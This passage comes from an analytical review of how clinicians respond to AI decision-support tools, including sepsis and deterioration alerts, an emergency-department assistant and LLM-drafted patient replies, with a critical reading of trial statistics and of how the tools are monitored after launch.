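| Fully followed | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Partly followed | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Two-thirds of the unjustified responses (487 of 716) came from clinicians who did some of what the alert advised. A further 30% came from clinicians who did none of it, and only 2% from clinicians who did all of it. The typical failure was to stop halfway, for example by changing a drug but not ordering the test that went with it. (That example is invented, because the diagram does not record which part clinicians left out.)

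The diagram also separates the responses by the quality of the advice.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe (918) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral (40) | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe (42) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians could partly distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice. They turned down 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, which is a d′ of about 0.5 in signal detection terms. The intensive care doctors who had just examined their patients and chosen their own doses had a d′ of about 1.5. The Kenyan figure is imprecise because there were only 42 unsafe recommendations, and clinicians who partly followed unsafe advice may have left out the dangerous part.

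Clinicians acted at least partly on 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (60%), compared with 58% in the review of the first version. The two panels may not have used the same standard, but there is no sign that the redesign made clinicians better at rejecting harmful advice. The redesign mainly succeeded in showing advice to clinicians who would not have asked for it.

The clinicians did not follow 17 unsafe recommendations and 206 safe ones, or about 12 safe for every unsafe. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, patients would have been better off if the clinicians had followed every recommendation. Their review would have done more good than harm only if following an unsafe recommendation did more than about 12 times as much harm as ignoring a safe one. That is possible, since some of the safe advice may have been trivial, while a wrong drug can do serious harm.

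The panel's verdicts also warrant some caution. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary, and a clinician may have had good reasons for following only part of it. For example, the patient might have been unable to pay for a test, or might have mentioned something missing from the notes.

The trial also does not show why clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Researchers did not record how many alerts a clinician had already seen that day, or what else was happening in the room. Alert fatigue is one possible reason, but so are disagreement, lack of time and a waiting patient who had already heard a different plan. The results are evidence against the idea that accuracy alone will persuade clinicians, since the alerts were mostly good and clinicians still left most of the advice partly or wholly undone.

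### A similar trial in Nigeria

A trial at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, supports the same conclusion and had a better way to judge the advice. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had 21 community health workers examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on each plan, which the health worker could then revise. A doctor then examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment, and rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. One of the researchers works at the World Bank, which paid for part of the study.

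The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and the health workers followed 34% of them. The researchers used a second language model to judge whether each change would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. Health workers followed about 37% of the changes judged to bring it closer and 34% of those judged to take it further away, so they were barely better than chance at telling the two apart. They also reported after 95% of the visits that the advice had helped them give better care.

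The doctors who had seen the patients found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The advice led health workers to order fewer needless malaria tests, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections, nearly all of which came back negative.

For 59 of the patients, chosen because the doctors' ratings were especially bad or had changed a lot, academic doctors also reviewed the plans afterwards from the written records. They found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right, particularly about the long-term danger of high blood pressure, which seemed to account for much of the disagreement. But the reductions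 in errors at Penda were also measured by doctors reading records, without anyone examining the patients a second time.

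## Hospital deployments: prediction alerts, on-demand assistants and drafted replies

Penda's clinics tried advice on request and then advice that appeared automatically. Hospitals use both methods, and some also have software that drafts replies to patients' messages. The main danger with an automatic alert is that nobody responds. Clinicians may never open an on-demand assistant, and they may send a drafted reply without reading it properly.

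### Two sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, which makes one of the main American EHRs. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

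*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review that covers the study, reports results that amount to the model flagging 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that the model missed about 1,800 stays that involved sepsis. They also imply that it flagged about 7,000 stays, fewer than 900 of which involved sepsis, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about seven times out of eight.

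Epic had reported better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers attributes the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, presumably the hospitals that most need a good sepsis alert.

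Some of the model's apparent accuracy may have come from clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites an evaluation in which the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole stay, but 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% with only the data from before they ordered a blood culture. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders particular tests, and a model can learn to predict sepsis from those orders, in which case its alert reaches a doctor who already suspects it.

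The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, did much better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two years of use at five hospitals.

| | Epic Sepsis Model | TREWS |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital encounters | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Alerts per 100 encounters | about 18 | about 7 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 82% |
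| Share of alerts correct | 12% | 38% of those that clinicians evaluated |

The last row exaggerates the difference somewhat. Wong and colleagues checked the Epic alerts against patients' records, whereas the TREWS figure is the share of alerts that clinicians confirmed after seeing them. If automation bias led some clinicians to agree too readily, the share of alerts that were correct is lower than reported. The two studies also covered different hospitals and defined sepsis differently.

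Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that users of most other systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. To find out why TREWS did better, they interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the sites, a 285-bed community hospital.

Clinicians trusted TREWS because colleagues recommended it, because they had seen it work, and because they could question its developers and ask for changes, not because they understood the model. Several wrongly thought it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the previous alert had done. Clinicians seldom had time to look at the display of which inputs had mattered most, and did not expect it to change their decisions. This fits experiments that have found small benefits from explanations, although people are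 not always good judges of what influences them.

One of those changes, made at the clinicians' request, was to delay the TREWS alert until the patient had a sign of organ damage. This gave up some early warning but gave doctors something to confirm at the bedside. The old alert had also kept prompting doctors to repeat a blood test for patients in whom they had already ruled out sepsis. Some interviewees still worried that colleagues would rely on the new system and stop assessing patients themselves.

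*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* also reports the best-known result about TREWS and survival. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the rest. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies death rates of roughly 14% with confirmation within three hours and 18% without it.

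Clinicians' response times were not randomised, so a prompt response could partly be a sign that staff had attention to spare. On an overstretched ward, staff may take hours to respond to an alert and hours to give the patient antibiotics. Patients there would do worse even if the alert had no effect.

Few studies of sepsis alerts measure what happens to patients. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of its 11 studies reported clinical outcomes. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. That result is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show that alerts save lives.

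### Alerts that go to a rapid response team

A hospital can also change how often an alert repeats and who receives it. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a program that recalculates each patient's risk of deterioration every 20 minutes and sends a page when the risk is high. It then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours. Without this pause, a patient who remained above the threshold could set off 18 pages in those six hours.

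RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends its alerts to rapid response teams, critical care staff who go to patients who are getting worse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. According to Becker's Hospital Review, staff first adjusted the alerts, which fired too easily, and then set three levels: green up to a score of 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. A red alert goes to the response team's phones, not to the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

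Nahass, Hanna and colleagues evaluated the system in a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) summarises the results.

| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| Stays with a rapid response call | 25.3% | 37.5% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, that would lower the rate to about 19.8%, a relative fall in risk of about 14%. HIT Consultant (2026) calls the result an 18% reduction in mortality, but when deaths are this common, the percentage fall in odds is noticeably larger than the fall in risk.

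A reduction of 33 deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients would still be impressive. But the figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the group developed the alert while finishing its move to Epic's record system, which was due for completion in October 2024.

The definition of a high-risk patient could also distort the death rate. The score depends on what staff record, and training may have led them to record vital signs more often. Patients who were only briefly unwell might then have crossed the threshold when previously they would not have. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the change, and closer recording then added 242 milder cases who all survived, the death rate would drop from 23.1% to 18.6% with the same number of deaths. This is an extreme case, and risk adjustment should correct for part of the problem. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would be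 a useful check.

The size of the benefit is another reason for caution. About 122 more of every 1,000 high-risk patients had a rapid response call. If those extra calls alone prevented 33 deaths, about one in four saved a life. It seems more likely that other changes helped. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm", and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, on-screen alerts and automatic notifications.

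An earlier study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), had a stronger design. It compared patients on four general medicine units whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sharp difference between them is probably due to the alert. The rate of care escalations, which included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, who are not the sickest.

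In that study, fewer rapid response calls meant that nurses and doctors had dealt with problems sooner, while in New Jersey more calls meant that the alerts were reaching the team. A hospital that tracks these calls therefore has to decide beforehand whether an increase or a decrease would count as an improvement.

The best evidence that a deterioration alert can save lives comes from a different program, which uses machine learning to analyse notes and records as nurses write them. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the program and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

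Results for other kinds of prediction also seem to depend on how hospitals use the software. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found a clear difference between AI built into clinical routines and AI that only delivered passive alerts. In one of its more successful examples, machine learning prompted clinicians to talk to seriously ill patients about their wishes, and the share of patients with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Hospitals that rebuild a routine around an alert usually also train and supervise staff, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the alert's design.

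### An assistant that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is an assistant for emergency doctors at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. It uses several language models to analyse a patient's data and suggest diagnoses and treatments. A 2026 evaluation in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the assistant. Yesil (2026) reports the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

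Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

At that hourly rate of decline, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening the assistant at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance after four hours and 13% after eight. A patient who arrived near the end of a shift would see a doctor who was less likely to open the assistant, at a time when the doctor might need it more.

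Yesil writes that "shift fatigue directly drove this disengagement", but hours on shift do not measure fatigue. Later in a shift, doctors may also have more patients to keep track of, or they may be finishing work on existing patients and have fewer new ones to ask about. Those hours may also fall at the busiest time of day.

Fatigue also does not readily explain why use fell from week to week. Doctors rest between shifts, so use should recover each day unless tiredness builds up over the month. Fading novelty could explain why doctors opened SHAKED less in the fourth week than in the first, but not why they opened it less in the eighth hour than in the second, so the declines probably had at least two causes.

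Doctors may also have learned what the assistant was good for. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63). If doctors stopped asking about cases they could handle alone, little would be lost from lower use. That would explain some of the weekly decline, but not lower use later in a shift, because patients do not become simpler as a shift goes on.

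To separate these explanations, researchers would need to analyse the hour of the shift, the week of the study and each doctor's number of patients together. Use should drop on busy days even in the first hour if workload matters most, and late in the shift even on quiet days if fatigue does. The reported results do not include such a test, so the cause remains unknown. Ancker and colleagues faced a similar problem in distinguishing overload from desensitization among clinicians who received automatic alerts.

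The evaluation also provides little evidence of how well doctors reviewed the advice, because only one output in 100 was questionable and they had almost no mistakes to catch. With a sample of that size, the true rate of questionable outputs could be about five in 100.

SHAKED also did not clearly save time. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. Its developers had said in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) that it cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Those figures may cover different months and patients, but the trial had a comparison unit.

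Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, worries that doctors who rely on it constantly may become less able to decide for themselves, as navigation apps have weakened people's sense of direction (Shahaf, 2026). The news site ynet published Shahaf's article, which is in Hebrew, in partnership with the hospital. Shelly proposes leaving a deliberate gap in the reasoning for the doctor to fill, which resembles the designs in which clinicians commit to an answer first. But this would make the tool more work to use, and doctors already tend not to open it late in a shift.

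Clinicians may keep using an assistant for longer if it saves them a tedious search. At a European university hospital, Yuksel (2025) installed a language model inside the EHR, mainly to summarise records, find information and draft notes. In a one-month pilot, 28 doctors held 482 conversations with it. After the hospital-wide launch, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations in five months, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

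Average use fell from about 17 conversations per person a month to about three, though Yuksel describes the use as sustained. The pilot doctors were probably keener than most, and some later users may have joined partway through. Summaries are also hard to review, because a doctor who asks for one to avoid reading a long record can't easily notice what it left out.

### Drafted replies in daily use

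Drafted replies appear without the clinician requesting them, and the clinician can ignore them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several in which clinicians received drafts for real patient messages. Those studies all used GPT-4, which is now old, so clinicians may use drafts from newer models more often.

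| Live study | Material | Drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 21,323 drafts | 12% | Not reported |
| Afshar and colleagues | 10,178 drafts | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not reported |
| Garcia and colleagues | 9,621 drafts | 20% | No change in reading, writing or reply time |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 10,679 replies | Not reported | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |

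The rise to 35.8% in Afshar and colleagues' study came after 17 nurses joined the 27 doctors. Nurses may find the drafts more useful, since those in the study by English and colleagues were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool. Improving the model's instructions reduced the number of negative ratings but did not increase use.

Clinicians rarely sent drafts unedited. In Afshar and colleagues' study, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that figure is a share of all drafts, they made few or no changes to about 15% of the drafts they used. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, likewise found that clinicians in the live pilots used few drafts and edited almost all of those they used.

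This looks more careful than doctors' behavior in the simulation with planted errors, where 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. In daily work, clinicians can discard a poor draft and write their own reply, so many errors may never reach the editing stage. But the live studies in Hu and colleagues' review did not measure how many errors clinicians missed. The simulation also showed that editing a draft does not prove that a clinician checked it. In Tai-Seale and colleagues' examples, however, doctors kept the model's pleasantries but changed the substance.

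Drafts saved so little time partly because clinicians also had to read the ones they didn't use. If a clinician spends ten seconds reading each draft and uses one in five, each draft used has to save more than 50 seconds of writing to save any time overall. At a use rate of 12%, it has to save more than 83 seconds. Many replies to patients are too short for a draft to save that much. Tai-Seale and colleagues also found that replies became significantly longer, which gives patients more to read and may prompt further questions.

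Clinicians often felt better off with drafted replies. In Garcia and colleagues' study, their scores for workload and exhaustion fell, although measured times did not. Editing a reply may be less tiring than writing one from scratch. However, the scores were collected before and after a pilot that clinicians knew was meant to help them, and only 73 of the 162 participants answered the survey.

If newer models write better drafts, clinicians will use more of them and may finally save time. But they will also see fewer mistakes, so some will probably stop reading the drafts closely. Writing most replies from scratch is inefficient, but clinicians who do it are at least thinking about each patient's question.

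### Monitoring the review after launch

Clinicians' habits can change within weeks, as happened with SHAKED's users, so a test at launch will not show how well review works a year later. Hospitals seldom report checking again. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

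Yesil's headline is too strong, because a hospital may monitor software without describing the monitoring in a paper, especially one written soon after launch. But other evidence gives it some support. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, examined how 20 studies evaluated their software. Eight tested it live or prospectively, and only two assessed it after implementation. Plans to detect drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change, were weak.

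Asking users to report problems is easy but unreliable. At Yuksel's hospital, feedback fell once the assistant became part of routine work. The software might have had fewer faults, or users might have stopped reporting them, and the number of reports doesn't show which. Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring. This can count how often clinicians open, accept or edit the software's output, but somebody still has to judge whether the clinicians were right.

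Such judgements accumulate slowly when the software makes few errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a hospital audits 100 a month, it will find about one error a month and need two and a half years to collect 30. Even if clinicians had caught half of those 30, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The hospital would learn faster by starting from cases that went badly, such as patients who moved to intensive care without an alert or who came to the emergency department after a drafted reply. It could also plant errors in training exercises, where they cannot reach a patient.

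Effective alerts are also hard to monitor, because preventing a predicted decline can make the alert look like a false alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 deterioration alerts are for patients who would get worse without help. If the response team prevents eight of those declines, only 12 of the flagged patients deteriorate. The alert's positive predictive value then appears to fall from 20% to 12%, and a hospital relying on this figure might switch off an alert that was helping patients. Reviewers need to consider what the team found and did at the bedside as well as what happened to the patient.

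Averages can also hide the times when review fails. A response rate of 60% might be the average of 85% in the morning and 35% at night. The hourly decline in SHAKED's use is a good reason to report results by hour of the shift and by each clinician's patient load. A hospital can do this by matching its EHR logs to its staff rota, without asking clinicians to fill in another form.
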